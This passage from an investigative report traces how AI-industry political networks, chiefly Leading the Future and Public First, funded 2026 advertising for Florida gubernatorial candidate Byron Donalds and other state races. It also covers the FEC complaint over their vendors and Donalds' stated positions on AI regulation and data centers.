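The last three probably describe mostly the same advertisements, so adding them would count the money more than once. Florida Politics reported the $2 million purchase, according to Suncoast Searchlight. The exact figure comes from Transparency USA's *Payees*, which ranks the companies and groups that receive Florida campaign money and lists Summit Ridge tenth. The figure includes payments from any Florida payer, but when Campaign Legal Center searched the state's records at the end of April, American Mission Florida was the only committee it found paying Summit Ridge.

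Most of the $2.25 million was probably for March. The committee had no reports due in Florida between April 10 and June 19, so a total published by June would have been based largely or wholly on its first-quarter report.

The August figure comes from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, and Insurance Journal published it the day before the primary. It is barely higher than the amount reported in March, which suggests that the committee bought little advertising in between. AdImpact's totals can be lower than what a committee pays its supplier, because the supplier may charge for production and text messages as well as airtime. In a Texas congressional race, for example, NBC News reported that the federal super PAC American Mission was spending $500,000 on advertisements for Chris Gober, while The Texas Tribune (2026) reported an AdImpact figure of about $372,000 for airing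 the ad.

If all of Summit Ridge's $2.25 million came from American Mission Florida, the committee had about $749,000 left, minus bank charges. It is unclear whether the committee spent that money in the general election. Its state reports for the summer and fall would show this.

The committee bought advertising itself and, at least in the first months, gave nothing to Donalds. The state's records listed only Summit Ridge and a bank as recipients of the committee's money when Campaign Legal Center searched them. Because the committee bought its own advertisements instead of giving to another committee that supported Donalds, it controlled their content and where they ran. Unless it raised more money later, it could have given others no more than the remaining $749,000.

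### Airtime in Tampa

The committee's state reports list Summit Ridge but not the television stations that ran the advertisements. WUSF, a public radio station in Tampa, traced some of the money through the stations' own records of political advertising sales, which are in public files hosted by the Federal Communications Commission.

WFLA-TV in Tampa received about $63,000 for 15-second advertisements that ran from early March to early April, and a similar sum for 30-second ones over the same weeks, according to a WUSF story published by Jacksonville Today. Shorter slots normally cost less, so the 15-second version probably ran more often. The two orders came to roughly $126,000, less than 6% of what Summit Ridge received. WUSF also found purchases in other television markets across the state.

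These records let readers check a committee's airtime station by station, even when the committee reports only one supplier. They don't show how much of the money that supplier kept, who filmed the advertisements or what any text messages cost.

Florida Politics reported in April that the committee had concentrated its advertising in the Panhandle and probably the Tampa Bay area, though the article's wording is unclear on the second. Both areas are outside the southwest Florida district Donalds represented in Congress. The committee may have chosen them because Republicans there had less reason to know him already.

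The advertising started within days of the March 4 transfer, more than five months before the August 18 primary. It overlapped with the end of the legislative session in which DeSantis' AI bill died, but the advertisements did not urge anyone to oppose the bill. They therefore make more sense as an early investment in Donalds than as part of the campaign against the bill.

### Why the advertisements left out AI

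The committee's ads focused on Trump rather than AI, although Moffatt had given AI as the reason when Leading the Future announced its support for Donalds. He said Donalds understood that "we're on the cusp of a magical era of technological advancement."

There was a practical reason for that message, since Trump's endorsement was perhaps the most useful fact about Donalds in a Republican primary and many voters did not know about it. In January, only 44% of Republican primary voters knew of the endorsement, according to polling reported in Space Coast Daily's *Florida Gubernatorial Candidate Byron Donalds Holds Commanding Lead in Republican Primary Poll*. By the spring, the share had risen to 53%.

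Both AI networks used the same approach in other races. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* found no reference to AI in their advertisements for the year's first congressional primaries. Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democrats, praised two former members of Congress from Illinois for voting for the Affordable Care Act. It attacked New York assemblyman Alex Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration authorities. Bores said he had quit over that work. A Palantir co-founder had given money to Leading the Future's network.

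Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long campaigned this way, choosing candidates for their position on one issue and then advertising whatever is most likely to win votes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the group used a questionnaire and candidates' public records to decide whom to support. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival network Public First, acknowledged that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind."

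Mentioning AI in Florida was also risky. Donalds' opponents were already attacking him over data centers, and an advertisement praising him as a friend of the AI industry could have helped them. Still, an advertisement could mention AI. In the spring poll, 75% of Republican voters supported a national AI framework that would set safety standards, and Public First's own advertisement for Donalds later praised him for protecting children from AI.

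Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, saw both networks' spending as an attempt to gain access. Sullivan said that despite their differences over AI policy, the two sides "agree money gets you in the room." If she is right, the content of the advertisements mattered less than Donalds knowing who had paid for them. Donalds' spokesman, Gates McGavick, denied that the support could influence the candidate, who he said "answers to no one but the people of Florida."

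Another objection is that the advertisements gave viewers no reason to ask about Donalds' views on AI, which were why the sponsor supported him. The message was not deceptive, since Trump had endorsed Donalds and many Republicans would have considered that important. But anyone who voted for Donalds because of these advertisements was responding to Trump's endorsement, not expressing a view on AI regulation.

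### The complaint about the network's suppliers

Summit Ridge also received almost all the money that the federal super PAC American Mission spent on advertising. On May 5, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate American Mission and Think Big, alleging that each had used a newly formed company to hide whom it was really paying.

Campaign Legal Center cites American Mission Florida's payments as evidence that Summit Ridge had no customers outside Leading the Future's network, but the committee is not a respondent. The alleged violation concerns a federal reporting law, while the committee files its reports with the state.

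The complaint covers spending reported by the end of April 2026:

| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $4,366,188 | $6,715,802 |
| Main supplier | Summit Ridge Media Group | Lantern Production Consultants |
| Paid to that supplier | $4,152,882 | $6,499,447 |
| Share of spending | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Supplier's listed address | Mail center in Reno, Nevada | Mail center in Sparks, Nevada |

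Campaign Legal Center puts American Mission's share at 94.4%, excluding about $30,000 in overhead. Both suppliers registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no sign that either was seeking other clients.

Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year and to give the date, amount and purpose of each payment. A committee that hires an advertising agency usually doesn't have to list the agency's own suppliers, known as sub-vendors. The FEC allowed this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, relying on three facts about the agency:

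- It was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
- It had negotiated its contract at arm's length, as an independent business would.
- It expected to have other clients and did not have to work only for the campaign.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test because they worked only for Leading the Future's network and appear to have been set up for that purpose. If so, the super PACs should have named the businesses that made the advertisements, bought the airtime and sent the text messages. The group says hiding those names makes illegal coordination harder to detect, since a supplier might also be working for a candidate.

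The FEC has acted on hidden payments before. In one case, Louisiana Senate candidate Louis "Woody" Jenkins routed payments for phone calls through his media company because the phone business had links to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a supplier to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. The FEC also found probable cause against Steve Stockman's congressional campaign, which had paid other businesses through a company started by one of the campaign's officials.

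Unlike the investigators in those cases, Campaign Legal Center has no evidence of a particular hidden recipient or of a campaign official inside a supplier. It acknowledges that public records don't show whether Summit Ridge or Lantern has its own officers or employees, and it names no business that received money through them. Its case rests on the companies' formation dates, addresses and lack of other customers. Those are reasonable grounds for asking who runs the companies, but they don't establish that the companies did no work of their own.

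The complaint also relies on the wide range of services the companies supposedly provided, an argument that is stronger against Lantern than against Summit Ridge. Think Big paid Lantern for polling, research, direct mail and consulting as well as advertising, which is an unusual combination for a new company. Campaign Legal Center attributes research and polling to both suppliers, but its list of American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge includes neither. More than 99% of that money was for producing and placing advertisements and sending text messages, which one media agency could plausibly handle. The list also includes a $2,500 "bank fee", an unusual charge from an advertising company.

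Disagreement within the FEC is a further obstacle. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, arguing in part that a committee must name a sub-vendor only when its direct supplier is "merely a conduit" for the money. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, so three commissioners can block one. Under their reading of the law, Campaign Legal Center would probably have to show that Summit Ridge and Lantern simply passed the money on. Campaign Legal Center considers that reading wrong and was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed its complaint in May.

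The FEC keeps complaints and any replies from the accused confidential until it closes the case. Until then, the public would not see the super PACs' defense, and the lack of an announcement would not mean that the FEC had rejected the complaint.

American Mission kept using Summit Ridge, reporting another $48,952 for the supplier, dated July 16, in a July filing (American Mission, 2026). According to Citation Needed, the two super PACs' spending on federal races eventually reached $16.3 million for American Mission and $18.7 million for Think Big. Those totals don't show how much went through Summit Ridge and Lantern, but if the pattern continued, the amount in dispute grew to about three times the $10.7 million in the complaint.

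## What Donalds said about AI, and why rival AI groups both backed him

Byron Donalds said throughout 2026 that Florida should make its own rules for AI, although the national group funding American Mission Florida wanted a single federal standard. In private, he reportedly also endorsed a light federal standard. By the August primary, Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, had each spent more than $2 million on ads for him, and each said he was sympathetic to its cause.

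### "Florida should lead"

Donalds said at Florida Gulf Coast University in February that he was not against data centers but was "pro having a plan," according to a later Miami Herald editorial. He also discussed AI that month on the Fox Business program *Kudlow*. *Byron Donalds Says Parents, Florida Should Lead Regulation of AI* (Bakich, 2026) quotes him as saying that protecting children came first and that the state had a responsibility to keep parents in charge. He wanted Florida to set "clear guardrails" because he did not trust California, New York or Illinois to do it well.

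Leading the Future announced its support before the interview but sent American Mission Florida $3 million at least two weeks after it. The group therefore had time to learn that Donalds wanted state rules before it sent the money.

"Florida should lead" can also mean that the state should attract the AI industry. In April, Suncoast Searchlight took it as a sign that Donalds wanted more data centers. He may well have meant both, since he told *Kudlow* that new inventions had always produced "a larger economic pie." By mid-March he had signed a pledge on AI in schools from Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group. Moms for Liberty's *Parental rights and public safety define Byron Donalds’ bid for Florida governor* describes the group's demands as openness about which AI tools schools use, protection of pupils' data, and a guarantee that AI would only assist in the classroom.

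Donalds made his clearest statement on AI in Miami on June 1. According to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026), he said he had a "slight disagreement" with Trump and that states "do need to lead when it comes to setting a regulatory framework." He wanted Florida to let people stop others from using their name, image or likeness in AI-generated content. Asked about DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights, he said he would "look at that policy again next year," which does not commit him to signing it.

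His reason was that Congress rarely produces good policy. But he also said he didn't want California "leading the way" and thought this concern was why Trump sought a federal framework. Leading the Future has a similar complaint about a patchwork of state laws. On the same day, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

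Donalds held to this position until the primary. When a television interviewer asked him on August 17 for an issue on which he differed from Trump, he named AI and repeated that Florida should lead. In the excerpt in Grabien's *Rep. Byron Donalds*, he also says that children need protection from chatbots.

### What he reportedly said in private

The day before the primary, Insurance Journal carried a Bloomberg story reporting that Donalds had endorsed a light-touch federal standard "in private conversations and questionnaires." Bloomberg also reported that he had supported DeSantis' approach both privately and publicly, arguing that states must step in to protect children from AI.

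Bloomberg did not name the people Donalds spoke to, date the conversations or quote his written answers. His public statements are therefore better evidence of what he promised voters, but his private ones are more useful for explaining the advertising because they suggest what the two groups thought they were supporting.

Donalds could consistently hold both views. He might want Congress to regulate how companies build AI and states to regulate how children use it. Or he might want states to act only until Congress does, which fits the reason he gave in Miami. The difference would matter a great deal to Leading the Future, because in the second case he would accept a federal law that overrode Florida's. He doesn't seem to have said publicly which he meant.

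His wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, said on Fox Business on August 8 that Washington should "get out of the way" so AI companies could expand quickly. Bloomberg noted that the industry uses the same argument. Her remark does not establish the candidate's own position, and an argument against federal interference does not settle what Florida's government should do.

### Data centers and the attacks on his donors

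Donalds' opponents attacked him more over data centers than over chatbots. Paul Renner, a former Florida House speaker running in the Republican primary, accused him in May of trying to make the state "the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost." James Fishback said that Florida, "not the tech bros," should decide what gets built there, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. An account associated with Jay Collins' campaign shared an AI-generated video in which data centers and marijuana dispensaries overrun Florida under Donalds until Collins arrives dressed as Captain America, Action News Jax reported. According to PolitiFact, Collins, Renner and Fishback spent a good part of their July 2 debate on data centers, and Donalds declined to attend.

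Donalds had responded in June with an advertisement telling Floridians that they would not pay for data centers if he became governor, and that he stood with both Trump and DeSantis on the issue. He said a company that failed to protect "our pocketbooks or our people" would not be allowed to build.

On July 20 he announced a bill in Congress that would require data centers to get all their electricity and water from private sources instead of the power grid and public water systems. *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity* (Brown, 2026) called this noteworthy for a candidate with the AI industry's support. The bill was closer to the industry's position than this suggests, since several large technology companies had already agreed with the Trump administration to pay for new power sources. Donalds said that developers were "more than willing"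 to cover these costs because it would calm the opposition. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the companies were afraid of being "run out of town or banned."

Donalds also overstated what Florida had already done. He claimed on July 22 that Senate Bill 484, the data center law DeSantis signed in May, "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers." Putterman (2026), in *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers*, rated this half true:

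- The law tells state regulators to "reasonably ensure" that data centers using 50 megawatts or more pay their own costs, but it doesn't cap anyone's rates.
- It covers the four investor-owned utilities that serve about 75% of Floridians, and leaves out city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives.
- Utilities can still pass on higher fuel costs, even if demand from data centers contributes to them.

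David Jolly, the Democratic nominee, wanted a one-year halt to new data centers. Donalds opposed a statewide halt but supported efforts by cities and states to regulate large sites, according to *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers* (Newborn, 2026). In an August 3 radio interview, he said that candidates who proposed bans hadn't "done their homework." He said Florida's grid had 5 gigawatts to spare, enough for at most five of the largest centers, and that newer designs use much less water. When asked whether voters had changed his mind, he said they had given him more time to do research.

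By September, Jolly and the Florida Democratic Party were attacking Donalds over data centers, as Perry (2026) reported in *Debate about data centers emerges in Donalds-Jolly gubernatorial race*. Jolly also criticized Donalds for accepting donations from companies connected with AI. Saunders (2026), in *Florida governor's race turns to ideology, affordability and donor ties*, describes Democrats' attacks on Republican donors as a response to Donalds' efforts to portray Jolly as an ally of socialism.

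American Mission Florida was not the only basis for the complaint about AI money. Donalds' own campaign had taken dozens of contributions from AI companies, according to Putterman. Some coverage also mistook Leading the Future's spending pledge for money Donalds had received. Bakich wrote that the group had donated $5 million to the campaign, and the Miami Herald wrote that Donalds had received at least that much from it.

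Donalds answered the criticism in the radio interview, which appears in Jacksonville Today's *Rep. Byron Donalds takes questions on ‘First Coast Connect’* (2026). He called political donations a form of free speech and said, "I'm not bought and paid for by anybody." He also said that his policies had hardly changed in 15 years and that he told prospective donors about his plans instead of asking what they wanted. That may be true of his own fundraising, but outside groups asked for his views in questionnaires.

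### Since the election

After he won, Donalds wrote on X, "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." He added that Florida would protect its water, electric bills and residential neighborhoods. The pledge on local refusal was more definite than the commitment in his June advertisement, because it would let a community refuse a data center even if the developer paid all its own costs.

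A project in Auburndale, a city between Tampa and Orlando, soon showed how hard the promise could be to keep. A developer wants to turn two warehouses there into a data center that would need about 350 megawatts of power at first and perhaps 700 later. Hundreds of people came when the city commission heard residents' concerns on November 16, and most seemed opposed, according to *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026). The city was considering a one-year halt to new data centers, but this project would be exempt because the site's existing zoning allows a data center.

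Fishback went to the meeting and called on Donalds to oppose the project. Commander asked Donalds' campaign and transition team for comment, but the article, published on November 17, includes no reply. Aubrey Jewett thought Donalds could speak out before taking office but warned that the owners might sue if officials tried to stop them now. It is also unclear from Donalds' promise who speaks for a community when residents object to a project their government approved three years earlier.

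Donalds' reported statements as governor-elect have been about data centers. He does not appear to have said since November 3 whether he would sign a new AI Bill of Rights or accept a federal law that overrode it.

### Public First

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want legal safeguards on AI. The network consists of a nonprofit parent, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

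Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million in February and had given nothing since. Most of the other donors are unknown, though Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

The super PACs do disclose their donors. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of the company's employees gave about $3.15 million in total, including $1 million from Amodei. The profile also reports that some critics suspect Anthropic supports regulation that would help its own business.

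Both networks say they want national rules and protection for children, so their dispute is narrower than their spending suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) describes where they differ. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson accepts that a "comprehensive federal approach" could replace them. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto denies that his group opposes all state laws and points to its support for New York's RAISE Act. The group supported that law only after the governor had weakened its penalties and reporting rules. The two sides disagree mainly about how strict the rules should be and what Congress must pass before it stops states from acting.

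Public First Action began advertising for Donalds in mid-July as part of a $15 million project for Republicans who had supported AI safeguards. At least the first $7 million paid for advertisements featuring Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so the project promoted a position as well as candidates. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the group hoped to appeal to conservatives who want AI rules. The group had reason to seek their support because its super PACs had spent mostly on Democrats. Citation Needed counted $23.3 million in spending by those super PACs, two-thirds of it supporting Democrats, and most of that supporting Alex Bores in New York.

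| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising for Donalds began | March 2026 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Organization that paid | American Mission Florida | Public First Action |
| Spending by mid-August | More than $2 million | More than $2 million |
| Main message | Trump's endorsement | Protecting children from AI |
| Stated reason for support | He knows Florida's future "depends on embracing American innovation" (Jesse Hunt, spokesman) | He "has been unequivocal that states should have a role" (Chris Stewart) |

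Public First's advertisement addressed Donalds' position on AI, praising him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" on children's safety, but it didn't mention his reported support for a federal standard. Leading the Future's advertisements didn't mention AI at all.

But the money behind Public First's advertisement is harder to trace than American Mission Florida's, because most of Public First Action's donors are secret. A spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic's $20 million could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, not for politics. An advertisement that praises a candidate's AI policy a month before his primary could count as either, so the restriction doesn't settle whether Anthropic's money helped pay for it.

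### Agreement, access or rivalry

Each group may have believed that Donalds agreed with it. Stewart's explanation is easy to check, because Donalds said publicly on June 1, six weeks before Public First's advertising began, that states should lead. Stewart added that states especially needed a role while the federal government was slow to act, which is close to Donalds' argument.

Hunt's explanation is vaguer. Almost any Republican candidate would claim to embrace innovation, and Hunt did not mention the federal standard that Leading the Future considers important. If the group relied on Donalds' private endorsement of such a standard, it had a good reason to support him in February. Its continued praise for him in August is harder to explain, because by then he had publicly said that he disagreed with Trump about the standard. The group may have expected him to give way once Congress acted,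 or it may have cared less about his exact position than about staying on good terms with him.

Issue One's Bela Sullivan and Jewett both favor the explanation that the groups were buying access. Jewett said interest groups give because they want "access and influence with who they think is going to be elected." Donalds was an obvious choice because he had led the primary since Trump endorsed him. He also hardly needed the help. By August, his campaign and political committee had raised more than $100 million, about 25 times what the two AI groups had spent on advertisements for him, assuming each had spent little more than $2 million.

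The groups' choices elsewhere are consistent with a preference for likely winners. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores'. These records don't show whether the groups picked likely winners or helped their candidates win. The two networks also did not always back the same candidates. In Florida's 25th congressional district, Public First backed a Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz.

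Leading the Future may have wanted access to Trump as much as to Donalds. According to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, the $5 million pledge was reportedly meant to strengthen the group's relationship with the White House. That would explain why the group chose Florida for its first state race, built its advertisements around Trump's endorsement, and backed Donalds despite his support for state AI laws.

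Rivalry explains Public First's spending but not Leading the Future's. Public First entered the race four months after Leading the Future, and Bloomberg reported that Public First was spending millions in various races to counteract the other group. Sullivan described the two as trying to outspend each other. But Leading the Future started spending before Public First was advertising for Donalds, and its reported spending had barely risen by mid-August, a month after Public First's advertisements began. If Leading the Future had been trying to outspend Public First, it would have increased its spending in response.

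On this evidence, Public First probably wanted both to reward Donalds' public statement and to respond to a rival group already involved in the race. Leading the Future's spending looks more like an attempt to gain access, supported by some private assurance about federal policy. This doesn't show that Donalds offered anything in return, and his campaign said he answers only to Floridians. Jewett and Sullivan were describing how interest groups usually behave, and neither pointed to a particular meeting or promise.

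The questionnaires would be the most useful documents for explaining why both groups backed Donalds. If he gave them the same answers, each could have sincerely supported him on that basis. If he stressed a federal standard to one and states' rights to the other, their claims to agree with him would be better evidence of his skill as a candidate than of his policy. The groups' own records could show whether they considered other candidates, and whether Public First would have advertised for him if Leading the Future had stayed out.

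The groups' behavior after January will also help distinguish these motives. If Donalds signs a strict state AI law and Leading the Future keeps supporting him, agreement on policy can't have been its main reason for backing him. The same would be true of Public First if he vetoed such a law and it kept supporting him.

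## Leading the Future in other state races

Florida was the first state contest Leading the Future entered, and Donalds was the first candidate for governor it supported. The group later endorsed 18 Republicans in eight state legislatures and backed Ty Masterson, who narrowly lost the governor's race in Kansas. It is known to have put about $5.3 million into state races, compared with $37.6 million into federal ones. It does not seem to have set up another committee like American Mission Florida.

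### Why state offices matter to a group that wants federal rules

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argues that AI policy needs a national framework because states cannot protect people and encourage innovation "in piecemeal fashion." In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Jenkins (2026) pairs this argument with an April remark by Zac Moffatt, one of the group's leaders, that states "play a critical role in getting this right."

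The two statements are compatible as long as Congress has not acted. States have led on AI regulation for the past three years, and a group that ignored them would have had no influence over the laws they were passing. A federal law did not look close either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that "little energy" was going into writing federal standards before the midterms.

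State officials can also help the industry by doing nothing, as Florida's House did when it ignored DeSantis' bill.

### Eighteen Republicans in eight states

Leading the Future announced its first state legislative endorsements on April 23, 2026. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026) lists them:

| State | Endorsed |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Rep. Justin Wilmeth |
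| Florida | House Speaker Daniel Perez; Reps. Sam Garrison and Fiona McFarland |
| Georgia | Sens. John Albers and Shawn Still |
| Michigan | House Speaker Matt Hall; Reps. Parker Fairbairn, Rylee Linting and Bill G. Schuette |
| Mississippi | Rep. Jill Ford; Sen. Bart Williams |
| Pennsylvania | Rep. Alec Ryncavage; Sens. Tracy Pennycuick and Greg Rothman |
| Texas | Rep. Trent Ashby, running for state Senate; Brett Ligon, a candidate |
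| Utah | Sen. Daniel McCay |

The Floridians endorsed included Perez, the speaker who had refused to take up DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights, and Garrison, who was in line to succeed him. The endorsement came eight days after DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session and five days before Perez told the House it would not consider AI. American Mission Florida's money had gone into the governor's race, but by late April its funder was also publicly supporting House leaders.

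Perez stated his position on March 4, seven weeks before the endorsement, so the endorsement can't explain it. The group was more likely rewarding him for that position. Nobody has reported that Perez or Garrison offered anything in return, and Garrison still urged the House in November to treat the dangers of AI as urgent.

It is hard to say what the 18 received. The anonymous online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) describes the support as "paid awareness campaigns" run by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm. These were issue ads, so they didn't appear in the reports that state political committees file, and the tracker found no disclosed amounts. It also counts 16 legislators, while The Hill lists 18. There also seems to be no published tally of how the 18 did in November.

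Leading the Future said in April that a slate of Democratic state lawmakers would follow soon. By mid-August, Jenkins still reported only the 18 Republicans, and no later slate seems to have received coverage. The network has been much less one-sided in congressional races. Citation Needed counts $18.8 million of the network's federal spending as supporting Republicans and $10.6 million as supporting Democrats.

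### Kansas

Ty Masterson, president of the Kansas Senate, was the network's other candidate for governor. Leading the Future had spent $800,000 supporting him by the time he won the Republican primary in August, according to Jenkins. Like Donalds, he had Trump's endorsement, which led former governor Jeff Colyer to drop out. Masterson won 43.2% of the vote against six other candidates, nearly twice the share of his closest rival, businessman Philip Sarnecki, according to JC Post's *Kansas Republican Ty Masterson concentrates gubernatorial campaign on generational change* (2026).

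Data centers became an issue during the primary, when Sarnecki attacked Masterson for voting for data center tax breaks, as Carpenter (2026) reported in July. The Democratic nominee, state senator Cindy Holscher, had also supported incentives in 2025 but later called for a statewide pause on new projects. Masterson opposed a pause. He promised instead to make developers sign long-term power contracts and pay special rates for very large users.

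Jolly and Donalds had divided along similar lines in Florida. In October, Holscher called Masterson a "stooge for big tech."

Gibbs (2026), in *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race*, reported that Building the Future, the network's super PAC for candidates who favor data centers, spent about $1.5 million supporting Masterson. Masterson lost by fewer than 8,000 votes, and the result was not clear until November 12. Gibbs found no direct evidence that data centers decided the race, although some voters said the issue would influence them. Many things could have changed such a close result, including the advertisements on either side.

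The $800,000 and the $1.5 million are probably separate sums. Build American AI announced Building the Future on August 31, after the primary, so another part of the network, which Jenkins does not name, must have paid for the earlier support.

### The Florida method was not repeated

Leading the Future does not seem to have funded a new state committee anywhere but Florida. It reported spending $13,351,524 in the first three months of 2026, all of which went to its two federal affiliates ($10 million), Florida ($3 million) and operating costs, so none went to a committee in another state. A large transfer from April to June is also unlikely, for the same reason that a second transfer to Florida is.

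By the fall, the network had Building the Future, which Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, described as a group that would support and oppose both state and federal candidates. One super PAC could therefore advertise in a governor's race and a Senate race without a separate committee for each state. The main gap in this account is the unidentified source of the $800,000 in the Kansas primary, which a state committee could have supplied.

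| Race | Who paid | Known amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida governor | American Mission Florida | $3 million received | Donalds won |
| Kansas governor, primary | Not identified | $800,000 | Masterson won |
| Kansas governor, general election | Building the Future | About $1.5 million | Masterson lost |
| 18 state legislators | Build American AI | Not disclosed | No published tally |

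The newer method is harder to follow through federal records. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $2.51 million in federal independent expenditures by Building the Future as of December 1, all of it for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Those records don't show the group's spending in Kansas. The tracker also shows that Building the Future had reported raising nothing by September 30, so its reports to that date listed no donors. American Mission Florida's money, by contrast, appeared in Leading the Future's April report, four months before the Florida primary.

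Build American AI may matter more to state policy in the long run than any of these committees, because it planned to influence legislation directly, whoever won in November. It had about $50 million in August, Curi reported, and planned to spend millions on advertising, research and local organizing in favor of data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It said the campaign would expand as legislatures prepared bills for their 2027 sessions.

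AI companies have projects at stake in those states. OpenAI plans a large data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). Moore also cites a Transformer report that Build American AI spent more than half a million dollars earlier in the year to acquire a list of followers, which makes its claims of grassroots support harder to judge.

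The $50 million could also account for the roughly $39 million left unexplained in the network's April fundraising claim, although the total doesn't show how much had arrived by April. It was more than Leading the Future had at the end of June, so the part of the network with secret donors may now be richer.

### Meta and Google

By August, more than $20 million in AI-related money had gone into state races, according to a Tech Oversight Project count that Jenkins cites. Most of it came from Meta and Google, and it went largely to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Leading the Future's known contribution was $3.8 million, less than a fifth of the total.

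Meta built its political operation around the states. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* describes three of its committees. The American Technology Excellence Project, to which Meta gave $45 million, opposes state AI bills it considers onerous. Forge the Future supports Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats, the same party split that Leading the Future uses in federal races. Meta also has its own committee in California and joined Google in funding California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for state legislative candidates.

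The $65 million reported for Meta is probably its whole budget, including the earlier $45 million. Axios reported that the company was putting $65 million into Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, apparently on top of the $45 million. But Jenkins, citing the same New York Times reporting, gives $65 million as the amount that Meta-funded super PACs were prepared to spend on state candidates in places including California, Illinois and Texas. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for Meta's California committee, which add up to $65 million.

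Most of that budget was still unspent in early summer. The tracker had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees as of June 22. It uses federal, Texas and Illinois records but not California's, which may explain much of the difference between its total and the Tech Oversight Project's $20 million.

In five updates between March 5 and March 16, Making Our Tomorrow added about $286,000 in mail, digital advertising and voter contact across four Illinois races, or roughly $70,000 per race. Leading the Future's $3 million for Florida would have paid for more than 40 campaigns of that size. Putting the money into one governor's race instead is consistent with the view that it wanted a relationship with Donalds or Trump more than votes in legislatures.

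Public First backed a second candidate for governor, Marsha Blackburn in Tennessee, with an issue ad that cost at least $100,000, according to the tracker.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's most expensive attempt to influence state lawmakers was its spending against Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, more than the network is known to have spent on all state races combined.

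One early advertisement did cover AI, with the argument that laws like Bores' would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to WYSU. About half of Think Big's spending came in the last three weeks of the race. The tracker's running total rose from $4.06 million on June 1 to $8.15 million on June 19, four days before the vote.

Bores came a close second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Jenkins reported that three other AI-focused groups had spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. Public First's super PAC for Democrats spent the most, $13 million. Another of the three, launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. Bores' defeat is therefore poor evidence that the side with more money wins. Jenkins and WYSU both report that the advertising raised his profile in a crowded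 field.

The result also did little to advance the policy behind the advertisements, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law, the RAISE Act. He did not face a comparable campaign, although Leading the Future would have had reason to oppose both men if it had simply wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress. By then the group had accepted the law in the weaker form that New York's governor negotiated.

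Targeting the best-known sponsor makes more sense as a warning. Molly White, the technology researcher who runs Citation Needed's tracking project, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on regulation. After his defeat, Bores similarly said that his opponents had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," but he argued that they had failed.

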